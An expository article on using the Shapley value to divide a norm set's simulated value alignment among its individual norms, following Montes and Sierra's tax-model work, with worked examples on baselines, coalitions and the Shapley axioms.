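# Using the Shapley value to credit individual norms with a norm set's value alignment

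## Norms, values and the alignment of a norm set

The Shapley value is a method from cooperative game theory for dividing the gains of a joint effort among those who took part. In 2021 Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra, of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, proposed applying it to rules instead of people. They consider multiagent systems, in which a group of agents, at least some of them software, act in a shared environment. A designer sets rules for the group, simulates what happens, and scores how well the outcome serves an aim such as equality. The Shapley value then divides the credit for that score among the individual rules.

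*Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) introduced the use of the Shapley value to credit individual norms, as a tool for inspecting norms that a computer search had already found. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) set out the philosophical assumptions behind this method, examined which properties of the Shapley value still hold when it is applied to norms instead of players, and added the case of two aims pursued at once. In both papers, the number divided among the norms is the alignment of the norm set.

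### Norms with blanks to fill in

In this literature, a norm is a rule that a designer or authority imposes and that changes what agents may do or what follows from their actions. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) distinguishes these prescriptions from conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that spread through a population without anybody ordering them. Conventions are also called norms, but only prescriptions are relevant here.

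Montes and Sierra argue that building good values into agents requires access to every agent's inner workings, which the host of a platform often lacks because other people wrote the agents. Norms don't require this access because they regulate agents from outside. A norm can make a forbidden action impossible, which researchers call regimentation, or leave the action possible and attach a penalty to it.

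Most norms contain something adjustable, which Montes and Sierra call a parameter. Examples include the size of a parking fine, the minimum voting age, and a yes-or-no setting for whether a television viewer is a minor. They treat the norm itself as the rule with its parameters left unset. A norm set, which the sources call a normative system, is all the norms in force together, with their parameters set. Two tax codes with the same four rules but different rates are therefore two norm sets from one family. Adding a fifth rule creates a norm set outside that family, so the designer has to run the whole procedure again from scratch, which Montes counts as a major limitation of the approach.

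### From values to a single number

In the formal model of the society, a state is a complete description of everybody's situation at one moment, and the agents' joint action moves the society from one state to the next. A run is a chain of such moves. Norms alter these moves, as Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) illustrate in *Value alignment* with the example of a salary payment. Without taxes, receiving a salary takes a person's money from *x* to *x* plus the salary, while under a 20% income tax the same event takes it to *x* plus 0.8 times the salary.

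A value is a moral or social aim such as equality or fairness. Montes and Sierra borrow their account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats them as abstract aims that become specific goals in particular situations. Equality, for example, can mean effective redistribution of wealth in tax policy and an even split of the chores at home. An abstract aim cannot be used in a computation, so the designer has to translate it into a function that takes a state and returns a score between -1 and +1. A score near -1 means the state strongly opposes the value, 0 means it is neutral, and +1 means it strongly promotes the value. The agents have no say in this translation, and every later result depends on it.

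With a scoring function $f_v$ for the value $v$ in hand, the alignment of a norm set $N$ is

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v} = \mathbb{E}\left[f_v\big(\mathrm{out}(P^N)\big)\right]$$

where $P^N$ is a random run of the society under $N$, $\mathrm{out}$ picks the last state of that run, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected (long-run average) score. In words: let the society run under the norms, look at where it ends up, score that final state, and average over everything chance might do. A designer who cares about several values merges their scores into one before averaging.

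In practice, one estimates the expectation by Monte Carlo sampling, simulating many random runs and averaging their scores. Suppose four runs end in states with scores of 1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The estimated alignment is their mean, 0.6. Montes and Sierra use 500 runs of 10 moves each, so a single alignment figure requires simulating 5,000 moves of the whole society.

Neither paper gives a margin of error for such a figure, but the standard error can be bounded. Scores between -1 and +1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, so the standard error of a mean over 500 independent runs is at most $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045. The real error is probably a good deal smaller wherever the runs end in similar states. It still matters because any calculation of credit uses differences between alignments, and sampling noise most easily obscures small differences.

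The fixed length of the runs is also a choice. A norm set that needs thirty moves to even out wealth will get a mediocre score after ten. And since only the last state counts, a society that goes through misery before reaching a good final state scores as well as one that was comfortable throughout. Montes and Sierra allow for this objection by letting a designer score every state along the run and take the average or the minimum instead.

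### Other ways to score a norm

The measure that Montes and Sierra started from does depend on the whole run. Sierra, Osman and colleagues first presented it at a workshop in 2019. They represent a value by a function that assigns to each move from $s$ to $s'$ a number between -1 and +1 for how much a given agent prefers $s'$ to $s$ in the light of that value. Alignment is the average preference per move. With $x$ sampled runs of $l$ moves each, this is the sum of the preferences for all the moves divided by $x \cdot l$. *Measuring Value Alignment* (December 2023) keeps this approach and ties a norm's alignment to whether the norm leads to moves towards preferred states.

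Montes and Sierra depart from the older measure in two ways. They score the final state instead of the moves, and they score it for the society as a whole, from the standpoint of something like a tax authority, instead of collecting individual agents' preferences. They regard the second change as the bigger one, because it treats values as a standard that an outside examiner applies instead of something each agent holds.

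The first change can leave the ranking of norm sets unchanged. In one of the readings of equality that Sierra and colleagues try out, an agent's preference between two states is the drop in inequality from one to the other. When these preferences are added up along a run, the intermediate states cancel, leaving inequality at the start minus inequality at the end. Dividing by the number of moves only rescales this difference. So if the starting point and run length are fixed and the final-state score uses the same index of inequality, both measures must rank norm sets in the same order. (None of these papers draws the connection, but it follows from the formulas.) The measures can rank norm sets differently when the preferences do not cancel. For example, another reading multiplies equality in the new state by the agent's own relative gain on that move, so the total also depends on the intermediate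 states.

Sierra and colleagues also show how much alignment depends on the choice of function. They simulated 20,000 runs of ten games of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, although both would gain from cooperating. They compared no tax on winnings, a rising tax that takes a larger share of larger winnings, and a flat tax of one third. When one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random, the rising tax aligned best with equality understood as a shrinking gap. They also let an agent define "equality" as its own gain. With the same norms and players, the ranking then reversed for a player who always cooperated, with no tax first and the rising tax last.

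Other researchers do not use simulation. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) start from a list of candidate norms, such as rules for passengers at an airport border, some of which contradict or duplicate one another. They combine how much each one promotes the society's values with how the society ranks those values, then use a linear program (a standard optimisation technique) to pick the best consistent subset. As Sierra and colleagues object, the method takes each norm's support for a value as given and provides no way to calculate it.

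In later work from the same group, *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) derive a norm's support for a value from judgements about actions. In their running example, agents come across litter and can kick it aside or carry it to a bin. If cleaning up is good with respect to a value and failing to do so is bad, a norm that obliges agents to clean up promotes that value. The method does not use simulation to check whether the streets end up cleaner.

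Montes and Sierra call the approach of the 2018 work implicitly deontological, meaning that it treats a norm's moral standing as inherent in the norm. They call their own approach consequentialist because it treats a norm's support for a value as an empirical question about the norm's effects. Judging actions directly requires no simulator, and a critic can dispute the judgements one by one. But it cannot detect that a rule backfires, or that a fine achieves nothing because no one is caught. Simulation can detect both, though its accuracy depends on how closely the simulated society resembles the real one.

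The choice also determines whether crediting individual norms is a problem. In a linear program, each selected norm adds its own term to the total, so the designer can read off its contribution directly. Simulated alignment is a single score for an outcome that all the norms in the set helped produce, so it has no separate term for each norm.

### The tax model

Montes and Sierra illustrate every step on one small artificial society. It has 200 agents, whose starting wealth is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. Ten of them are evaders, who try to avoid paying taxes at every move. The model ranks all agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40, from group 1 (the poorest) to group 5 (the richest). Four norms then govern the society.

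| Norm | What it fixes | Parameters | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | Tax rate for each wealth group, as a share of current wealth | 5 | 0 to 1 each |
| n2 | Share of the common fund that goes back to each wealth group | 5 | 0 to 1 each, adding up to 1 |
| n3 | Probability of catching an evader at each move | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| n4 | Extra fraction that a caught evader pays on top of the tax owed | 1 | 0 to 1 |

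That makes twelve parameters, eleven of which can vary freely because the redistribution shares must add up to 1. The cap of one half on detection mimics the difficulties of real tax authorities.

In each move, every law-abiding agent pays tax into the common fund at its group's rate. An evader pays nothing unless the authorities catch it, in which case it pays the tax plus the fine, up to its entire wealth. The fund then grows by 5%, and each wealth group receives its share, which all its members, including evaders, divide equally. In a hypothetical example, the agents pay in 2,000 units, the fund grows to 2,100, and a group with a redistribution share of 20% receives 420, or 10.5 for each of its 40 members.

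Equality, in this society, means an even spread of wealth. Montes and Sierra measure the spread by the Gini index ($GI$), which averages the gaps in wealth over all pairs of agents and divides by twice the mean wealth. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one agent has everything. The score for a state $s$ is

$$f_{eq}(s) = 1 - 2 \cdot GI(s)$$

Fairness means that evasion should not pay. Its score depends on how many evaders end up in the poorest fifth:

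$$f_{fair}(s) = 2 \cdot (\text{share of evaders in group 1}) - 1$$

The fairness score is +1 if all ten evaders finish in group 1, the poorest fifth, and -1 if none do. Before any norm acts, the society is moderately equal and rather unfair by these definitions. Initial wealth is spread uniformly from 0, so the Gini index is one third and the equality score is about +0.33. On average a fifth of the evaders start in group 1, which gives a fairness score of about -0.6.

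The definitions are knowingly crude. Montes and Sierra present the model as a demonstration that remotely resembles real tax codes, not as a reliable picture of actual tax policy. Two features affect how its results should be read. First, the fairness score depends only on rank, so it doesn't matter how much poorer the evaders are than their neighbours, or whether they became poor through fines or through a policy that also ruined honest taxpayers. Second, the agents' behaviour is fixed. Evaders evade whatever the penalty, and everyone else always pays. A fine can therefore take money from an evader but can never deter one, although deterrence is a large part of what people usually expect fines to do.

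Montes and Sierra search for good settings for the twelve parameters with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate norm sets and repeatedly recombines the better ones. They run it separately for each value, maximising alignment with that value.

The search returns twelve numbers and one alignment figure, which do not show how much each of the four norms contributed to the alignment. Montes and Sierra wonder, for example, whether large fines might even harm equality. High alignment for the whole norm set leaves this open, since three useful norms can outweigh a harmful one. Measuring each norm's contribution requires alignments for norm sets with some of the norms missing, and therefore a baseline, meaning parameter settings that stand for a norm's absence. It also requires a rule for dividing up what the norms achieve only in combination, because a tax does not help the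 poor until another norm determines where the money goes.

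## What counts as one norm, and what it means to remove it

Before anyone can compute a norm's share of the credit, the designer has to choose which parameters belong together in a single norm and which settings to use as the baseline. Both choices must come first because calculating the Shapley value requires a complete list of norms and a score for every coalition. A coalition is any subset of the norms that can be in force while the rest are at the baseline.

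### Which parameters belong together

Montes and Sierra leave the division into norms to the designer. They regard the norms in a set as compatible by construction because each norm regulates a different aspect of how the society moves from one state to the next. Their one guideline is that parameters linked by a constraint should belong to the same norm. In the tax model, the five redistribution shares must add up to 1, so they form a single norm, n2.

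The guideline keeps the calculation from producing illegal norm sets when it removes norms. Suppose, in an invented example, that the redistribution shares are 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, from the poorest group to the richest, and that the baseline is 20% for every group. If each share were a separate norm, one coalition would contain only the poorest group's share. That group would receive 40% of the fund and the other four would receive the baseline 20% each, for a total of 120%. Because the total exceeds 100%, this norm set is not legal and has no alignment to use in the calculation. If the five shares form one norm, they all switch to the baseline together, and the total is 100% both before and after.

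The same reasoning works in general. A coalition takes all of each norm's parameters from either the norm set under study or the baseline. If both sets are legal and no constraint involves parameters from more than one norm, every coalition is legal too. In the tax model, this means that all 16 coalitions of the four norms are legal.

Under this guideline, the five redistribution shares receive a single credit, so the calculation cannot show whether payments to the poorest group mattered more than payments to the middle group. A constraint linking every norm, such as a legal ceiling on the combined burden of all taxes and fines, would make the whole code a single norm, with no separate norms to divide the credit among.

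When no constraint determines what counts as one norm, the designer can divide a norm set into norms in several ways. The five tax rates in n1 vary independently, so they could have been five norms. Detection and fines could have been one norm called enforcement.

The Shapley shares depend on where one norm ends and the next begins. In an invented case, one norm governs how officials detect evaders and another sets the fine. Neither raises alignment alone, but together they raise it by 1. A norm's Shapley share is its marginal contribution (the change in alignment when it joins a coalition), averaged over every order in which the norms could be added. The norm added second contributes the whole gain, and each norm is second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

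Now the designer splits detection into two norms, one obliging banks to report accounts and one obliging officials to check the reports, and both are necessary. The whole gain arrives with the last of the three norms. Each norm is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. Detection as a whole has gone from 1/2 to 2/3 and the fine has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3, although the society runs under exactly the same rules as before. (Where the effects of norms simply add up, splitting does no harm, because each part keeps its own effect.)

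Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a similar effect in machine learning, where researchers use the Shapley value to divide a model's output among its input features. Their example is the product of three inputs, each equal to 1 in the case being explained and 0 at the baseline. A method that treats the three inputs alike gives each 1/3. Deep SHAP, which works through a neural network layer by layer, gives the first two inputs 1/4 each and the third 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two before bringing in the third. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a defect because the credit should depend only on the result of the computation, not on how the network arranges it.

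That criticism is harder to make against norms, because someone always has to decide where one rule in a legal code stops and the next begins. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) even recommends grouping inputs that move together, such as all the prices in an economic model. It uses Guillermo Owen's extension of the Shapley value, which divides credit among groups first and then within each group. In the invented example, if the designer groups the two detection norms, each gets 1/4 and the fine gets 1/2. Splitting detection further within that group would not change the fine's credit, but the designer still has to justify the group.

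### Resetting a norm to its baseline

Deleting a rule outright would often leave the simulation unable to continue. Without n2, for example, the tax model would have a common fund and no instruction for paying it out. Montes and Sierra therefore keep every norm in place and "remove" one by replacing all its parameters with their baseline settings. The baseline is itself a norm set from the same family, subject to the same limits and constraints. For the tax model they choose it as follows:

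| Norm | Baseline setting |
|---|---|
| n1, tax rates | 0 for every wealth group |
| n2, redistribution shares | 1/5 for every wealth group |
| n3, probability of catching an evader | 0 |
| n4, extra fine | 0 |

A good baseline, in their view, leaves the initial state $s_0$ unchanged however long the society runs:

$$s_0 \xrightarrow{N_{bsl}} s_0 \xrightarrow{N_{bsl}} \cdots \xrightarrow{N_{bsl}} s_0$$

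This has to hold on every run, which is much stricter than holding on average. Montes and Sierra checked by simulation that the tax baseline meets this requirement. They found the baseline by intuition, which was possible because the model is simple, and they admit they have no systematic way to find one for other families of norms.

The requirement makes the shares easier to interpret. If the society's state doesn't change under the baseline, the baseline's alignment is the score of the starting state. The shares add up to the gain over the baseline, so they divide the moral progress that the society makes from its starting point. Montes and Sierra also consider a baseline with an alignment of exactly zero, so that the shares would add up to the norm set's whole alignment. They reject it because nobody knows whether such a baseline always exists or is unique. Its settings would also be hard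 to justify, since they would represent just enough regulation to produce an ethically neutral outcome.

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) favours the neutral option for a common type of neural network, because people often make decisions by comparing a model's output with a particular level. That makes sense for a loan model with a cut-off score, but it works less well for norms, because what counts as zero alignment depends on how the designer happened to scale the scoring function.

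Requiring that nothing change under the baseline can conflict with requiring that the baseline regulate nothing. Montes and Sierra described baseline settings as reflecting a lack of regulation in 2021 and a lack of evolution in 2022. The two descriptions agree in the tax model only because its agents do nothing except pay taxes and receive payments. If agents also traded with one another, wealth would shift without any regulation. The only norm set that kept everyone's wealth constant might be a ban on all trade, which is strict regulation. A designer would then have to give up one of the two descriptions.

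The requirement also allows more than one baseline, even in the tax model. With no tax and no detection, the fund stays empty and no evader pays a fine, so the redistribution shares and the size of the fine have no effect. Any legal setting for them would leave the initial state unchanged. Neither paper points this out, but it follows from the rules of the model and affects the credit each norm receives.

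In an invented example, two people own 20 and 80. A tax takes half of each person's wealth, and the redistribution norm splits the resulting fund of 50 equally. After one move, they own 35 and 65. Alignment, measured by the equality score from the tax model, rises from 0.4 to 0.7, so the gain to divide between the two norms is 0.3. Without a tax, each of the three baselines below leaves the initial state unchanged.

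| What happens to the fund when the redistribution norm is absent | Alignment with the tax alone | Tax's share | Redistribution's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person gets half | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 20% to the poorer person, 80% to the richer, so both get back what they paid | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Everything goes to the richer person | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The first row resembles the choice that Montes and Sierra made. When n2 is absent, their tax model still splits the fund equally among all five wealth groups, which already moves money from rich to poor. So n2 can get credit only for the effect of departing from equal shares, not for any equality that equal shares produce. The second row is arguably closer to what most people would mean by "no redistribution".

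### A baseline that reverses the ranking

A more familiar disagreement is whether to compare a new policy with no policy or with the one already in force. Suppose a designer wants to credit a new tax and a new fine. The baseline could have neither a tax nor a fine, or it could have the existing tax and no fine.

| | No tax as the baseline | Existing tax as the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with neither new norm | 0 | 0.45 |
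| Alignment with the new tax only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alignment with the new fine only | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Alignment with both | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Share of the new tax** | **0.55** | **0.075** |
| **Share of the new fine** | **0.15** | **0.175** |

When the baseline is no tax, the new tax adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after the fine, for an average of 0.55. The fine adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after the new tax, for an average of 0.15. When the baseline is the existing tax, the new tax adds 0.05 or 0.1, for an average of 0.075. The fine adds 0.15 or 0.2, for an average of 0.175, which makes it more important than the new tax.

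Both columns use the same new norm set, and the arithmetic is correct in both. The first column measures what it is worth to have this tax at all. The second measures what it is worth to change the old tax into the new one, which is probably what a government revising its tax code wants to know. But the existing tax keeps moving money while it is in force, so it fails the requirement that the initial state stay unchanged. A designer who follows that requirement can compute only the first column, although the formula works for both.

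### The same choice in inequality research and machine learning

Economists face this problem when they use the Shapley value to divide income inequality among sources such as wages and benefits, a method that Audoly and colleagues trace to Anthony Shorrocks. They can remove a source by setting it to zero for everybody, or by giving everybody the mean amount, which keeps the total from that source the same and removes only the differences between people.

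Suppose that two people earn wages of 20 and 80 and also get a benefit of 25 each. The Gini index is 0.3 for wages alone and 0.2 for total income. If removing an income source means setting it to zero, the Shapley value is 0.25 for wages and -0.05 for the benefit, so the benefit reduces inequality. If removing it means giving everyone the mean amount from that source, the Shapley value is 0.2 for wages and zero for the benefit, because everyone already gets the mean benefit.

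Setting the source to zero is suitable for finding out what abolishing the benefit would do, and using the mean for finding out which source's uneven distribution makes incomes unequal. Setting sources to zero also leaves the Gini index undefined once every source is gone, because the index divides by mean income. The example above counts inequality as 0 in that case, which is a further convention.

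The tax baseline mixes the two approaches in this dispute. It sets the tax rates, detection and the fine to zero. It sets the redistribution shares to the mean because five shares of zero could not add up to 1.

In machine learning, Sundararajan and Najmi analyse a method that they call Baseline Shapley. It scores a set $S$ of features by running the model on a mixed input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

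Here $x$ is the case to be explained and $x'$ is the baseline. Features in $S$ keep their actual settings and all others take their baseline settings. Montes and Sierra do the same with norms, using alignment in place of the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi show that other ways of switching features off lead to very different credits. In their view, this undermines the familiar argument that the Shapley value is the only rule with certain good properties, since researchers who all use the Shapley value can still disagree about the credits.

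Zero is a common choice for $x'$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zeros baseline can produce counterintuitive results, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. This matters for norms. Setting a tax rate to zero removes the tax, but setting a speed limit to zero forbids driving instead of removing the limit.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues that any single baseline input can be arbitrary and that the model's average output is easier to interpret. Applying this to norms would mean comparing a norm set's alignment with the average alignment of its whole family. Machine-learning models usually come with data showing how common each input is, but no comparable data exist for conceivable tax codes. The designer would have to invent the frequencies, which is no less arbitrary than choosing one baseline.

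*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) handles several baselines by computing the Shapley values for each and taking the mean, a method that can also be applied to norms. In the example with the new tax and the new fine, the mean is about 0.31 for the tax and 0.16 for the fine. These averages are well defined, but they hide the reversal between the two baselines, which is the most useful thing a designer could learn from trying both. It would be better to report the two sets of shares side by side.

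*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways of filling in absent features: drawing them at random, drawing them conditionally on other features, or following the causal structure of the data. The conditional method has a serious flaw, because it can credit features that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model did not use seven of its ten variables. The conditional method still credited those seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

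The equivalent for norms would be to fill in missing norms with whatever usually accompanies the ones present. If countries with heavy fines also tend to have high taxes, the fine would get credit for what the taxes do. A fixed baseline avoids this, so Montes and Sierra have good reason to use one, even though it is hard to choose.

Sundararajan and Najmi also see an advantage in having to choose a baseline. When a bank refuses someone a loan, an explanation is more useful if it mentions only what the applicant can change. Setting the baseline to the applicant's own values for fixed features, such as age, gives those features no credit. A designer could treat norms the same way. If a treaty fixes the fine, using the current fine in the baseline gives it a share of zero and divides the credit among the norms the designer controls.

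### Mixed norm sets and the behaviour of agents

Every coalition except the full set and the empty one combines tuned parameters with baseline settings. The genetic algorithm did not search for parameters that work well in such a mixture. It may have selected high tax rates because a particular redistribution scheme would return the money to the right groups, but a coalition without that scheme keeps the high rates. A poor score for that coalition can therefore mean that the tax is of little use by itself, or only that its rates were suited to the missing scheme.

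Sundararajan and Najmi note that Baseline Shapley is likely to construct unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with some pixels blacked out. A model may respond erratically to a picture unlike anything in its training data. A simulator avoids this problem because it applies the same rules of motion to a strange tax code as to a sensible one, so the resulting alignment is correct for the simulated society. It remains doubtful whether a tax code that no one would enact should influence the credit. Some machine learning researchers avoid such inputs by retraining the model on every subset of features. The counterpart for norms would be to retune the remaining parameters for each coalition.

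If agents react to norms, the designer also has to decide whether they keep the behaviour they show under the full norm set or adapt to each coalition of norms. The agents in the tax model never react to the norms, but Montes and Sierra intend their method to cover agents that reason about whether to comply, and they expect the best norm set to depend on how those agents reason.

The difference is greatest for norms that work by deterrence. Suppose that a tax and a fine together produce an alignment of 0.6 because the fine persuades everyone to pay. With the tax alone, half the population evades and alignment is 0.3. With the fine alone, or with neither norm, it is 0. If agents adapt their behaviour to each coalition, the tax's Shapley value is 0.45 and the fine's is 0.15. If the designer instead holds behaviour fixed at what agents do under the full norm set, everyone still pays without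 the fine. The tax alone then produces an alignment of 0.6, so its Shapley value is 0.6 and the fine's is 0, even though the fine is the reason everyone pays.

The formal definition of alignment suggests that agents should be able to change their behaviour when a norm is removed. Each coalition is itself a norm set, so its alignment has to come from runs of the society under that coalition. Agents keep the same decision procedure in every run but may make different decisions. If they learn from experience, they have to learn again under each coalition.

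Audoly and colleagues mention that in economics, removing an input can also mean switching off part of the model, such as price adjustment. The agents' reaction could be treated the same way and receive its own share. In the deterrence example, suppose that with the reaction switched off, half the population evades regardless of the fine. The tax then gets 0.4, and the fine and the reaction get 0.1 each. This shows how much of the gain depends on people changing their behaviour, but the two norms' shares now add up to 0.5 instead of the full 0.6.

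## The Shapley formula and its axioms applied to norms

After the designer lists the norms and fixes a baseline, simulation gives an alignment value for every coalition of norms. The Shapley formula uses these values to calculate one number for each norm, called its Shapley share.

### Two ways to write the formula

Montes and Sierra give the formula in two equivalent forms. The easier one to understand imagines that the norms come into force one at a time:

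$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left(\mathrm{Algn}_{P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\},\,v} - \mathrm{Algn}_{P_i^{\pi},\,v}\right)$$

Here $\phi_i(v)$ is the Shapley share of norm $i$ with respect to the value $v$, and $n$ is the number of norms. The sum runs over all $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \cdots \times 1$ orders $\pi$ in which the norms could be added. The coalition $P_i^{\pi}$ contains the norms that come before $i$ in $\pi$, so the bracketed term is the marginal contribution of $i$. The formula averages this contribution over all orders.

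Many orders place the same norms ahead of $i$ and differ only in how they arrange the others. Collecting these orders gives the second form:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left(\mathrm{Algn}_{S\cup\{i\},\,v} - \mathrm{Algn}_{S,\,v}\right)$$

$N$ is the full norm set, $S$ runs over every coalition that does not contain $i$ (including the empty one, which is the baseline), and $|S|$ is the number of norms in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the norms in $S$ come before $i$. Those norms can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways, and the norms after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways.

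With four norms, the weight is 1/4 for the empty coalition, 1/12 for each of the three coalitions with one norm and each of the three with two, and 1/4 for the coalition of all three other norms. Each size of coalition thus has a total weight of 1/4, so a norm's contribution when it is added first counts as much as when it is added last.

### Audits, fines and employers' reports

In an invented example, a government wants to make tax evasion unprofitable and has three norms. Audits (A) oblige the tax office to inspect accounts, fines (F) penalise evaders, and reports (R) oblige employers to declare the wages they pay. Fines have no effect unless an audit or a report exposes the evader, and exposure has no effect without a fine. Alignment is 0.6 for the coalitions AF, RF and AFR, and -0.2 for all the others, including the baseline.

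| Order in which the norms are added | Audits | Fines | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, F, R | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A, R, F | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| F, A, R | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| F, R, A | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| R, A, F | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| R, F, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley share)** | **0.133** | **0.533** | **0.133** |

The sum over coalitions gives the same result. For fines, the four coalitions are the empty one, A, R and AR, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Fines add nothing to the empty coalition and 0.8 to each of the others, so their share is 0.8 × (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) = 0.533. Audits add 0.8 to the coalition that contains only fines and nothing to any other, so their share is 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.133.

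Fines get four times as much credit as audits because reports can replace audits but nothing can replace fines. Audits get credit only in the one order where they are added after fines and before reports.

### Why the shares add up to the gain

The three shares add up to 0.8, the rise in alignment from the baseline's -0.2 to the full norm set's 0.6. Game theorists call this property efficiency, meaning that the shares add up to exactly the total gain.

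To see why it always holds, take the order A, F, R. Alignment starts at -0.2, stays there when audits arrive, rises to 0.6 with fines, and stays at 0.6 with reports. The marginal contributions add up to

$$\big(-0.2-(-0.2)\big) + \big(0.6-(-0.2)\big) + \big(0.6-0.6\big) = 0.6-(-0.2) = 0.8$$

Each intermediate alignment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last and the first survive. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For any order $\pi = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n)$ it reads

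$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\mathrm{Algn}_{\{\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_k\},\,v} - \mathrm{Algn}_{\{\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_{k-1}\},\,v}\right) = \mathrm{Algn}_{N,\,v} - \mathrm{Algn}_{N_{bsl},\,v}$$

where $N_{bsl}$ is the baseline. The right-hand side is the same for every order, so averaging over the orders doesn't change it. This is the proof that Montes and Sierra give.

The proof holds for a norm set's gain in alignment over the baseline, not for its alignment itself. In ordinary cooperative games the two are equal, because a coalition with no players has a value of zero by convention. Subtracting the baseline's alignment from every entry in the table produces such a game without changing any marginal contribution. Theorems about the Shapley value therefore hold for norms as long as they are applied to gains.

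Fines account for two thirds of the gain in alignment. Comparing their share of 0.533 with the alignment of 0.6, instead of with the gain, could make fines seem to account for almost all of the alignment. Percentages of the gain can also mislead when the gain is small. If a norm set raises alignment from 0.50 to 0.52 and its two norms have shares of 0.30 and -0.28, the first norm accounts for 1,500% of the gain, so it is better to report the shares themselves.

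### Null norms and zero shares

A null norm makes a marginal contribution of zero to every coalition. Since a Shapley share is an average of marginal contributions, a null norm's share is zero. If the government in the example also prescribed the colour of the tax form, and the colour affected nobody's wealth, that norm would have a share of zero. The other three shares would stay the same, because each order of the other three norms still appears equally often when the colour norm is deleted from every order.

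The reverse inference fails. Suppose that two taxes, *a* and *b*, each narrow the gap between rich and poor, but together they overshoot and leave the formerly rich much poorer than everyone else. The alignments (again invented) are as follows:

| Norms in force | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| *a* only | 0.4 |
| *b* only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.2 |

Norm *a* contributes +0.4 when it comes first. When it comes second, alignment falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so it contributes -0.4. Its share is the average of the two, which is zero even though it has a large effect in both cases. Norm *b* contributes +0.6 when it comes first and -0.2 when it comes second, so its share is 0.2.

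The same thing can happen to every norm at once. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to methods of dividing credit among the inputs of AI systems, describes a three-player game in which any one or two players achieve 1, but all three together achieve 0. If norms behaved like this, each would contribute +1 when added first, 0 when added second, and -1 when added third. All three shares would be zero, and so would the gain from the three norms together.

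A zero share does imply a null norm if the norm set is monotone, meaning that adding a norm to a coalition never lowers alignment. Every weight in the Shapley formula is positive, and every marginal contribution in a monotone set is zero or more, so the sum can be zero only if every marginal contribution is zero. The sum covers every coalition without norm $i$, so $i$ contributes nothing to any of them and is a null norm. The set of audits, fines and reports is monotone, but the pair of taxes is not, because adding *a* to *b* lowers alignment.

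The same reasoning limits how much a norm with a small share can contribute to any coalition, although Montes and Sierra do not draw this consequence. In a monotone norm set, no term in the Shapley sum can exceed the total, so a norm's marginal contribution to a coalition is at most its share divided by that coalition's weight. With four norms and a share of 0.02, the norm can add at most 0.08 when it comes first or last, but it could add as much as 0.24 to some coalition when it comes second or third. Because 0.24 is not negligible, a share close to zero is weaker evidence that a norm contributes little to every coalition than a share of exactly zero.

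Montes and Sierra test whether a norm set is monotone by taking every coalition, adding each missing norm separately, and checking whether alignment falls. Single additions are enough because adding several norms is the same as adding them one by one. Four norms require 32 comparisons, which use only alignments the designer already needs to calculate the shares.

Sampling noise makes this test stricter than it looks. The printed algorithm rejects a norm set if any estimated alignment falls, however slightly. Suppose one of four norms is null and the designer estimates each alignment from separate random runs. The null norm is then involved in eight comparisons, and noise alone makes alignment appear to fall in each about half the time. The chance that it never appears to fall is about 1 in 256. The test would usually reject a monotone norm set that contains a null norm, which is the case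 it should identify. A designer could allow a margin of error, or use the same random draws for every coalition so that a norm with no effect on the simulation produces exact ties.

### Symmetry, additivity and uniqueness

Two norms are symmetric if adding either one to any coalition that contains neither of them gives the same alignment. Audits and reports are symmetric in the example because adding either one leaves alignment at -0.2 without fines and brings it to 0.6 with fines.

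Symmetric norms always have equal shares. This can be proved by pairing each order with the order in which the two norms swap places. If audits come before reports in the first order, audits join a coalition that contains neither norm. In the second order, reports join that same coalition, with the same resulting alignment. If audits come after reports in the first order, audits join a coalition that already contains reports. In the second order, reports join a coalition that differs only in containing audits instead. These two coalitions have the same alignment by symmetry, and they become the same coalition once the missing norm joins. Audits therefore add as much in each order as reports add in the paired order, so their average contributions are equal.

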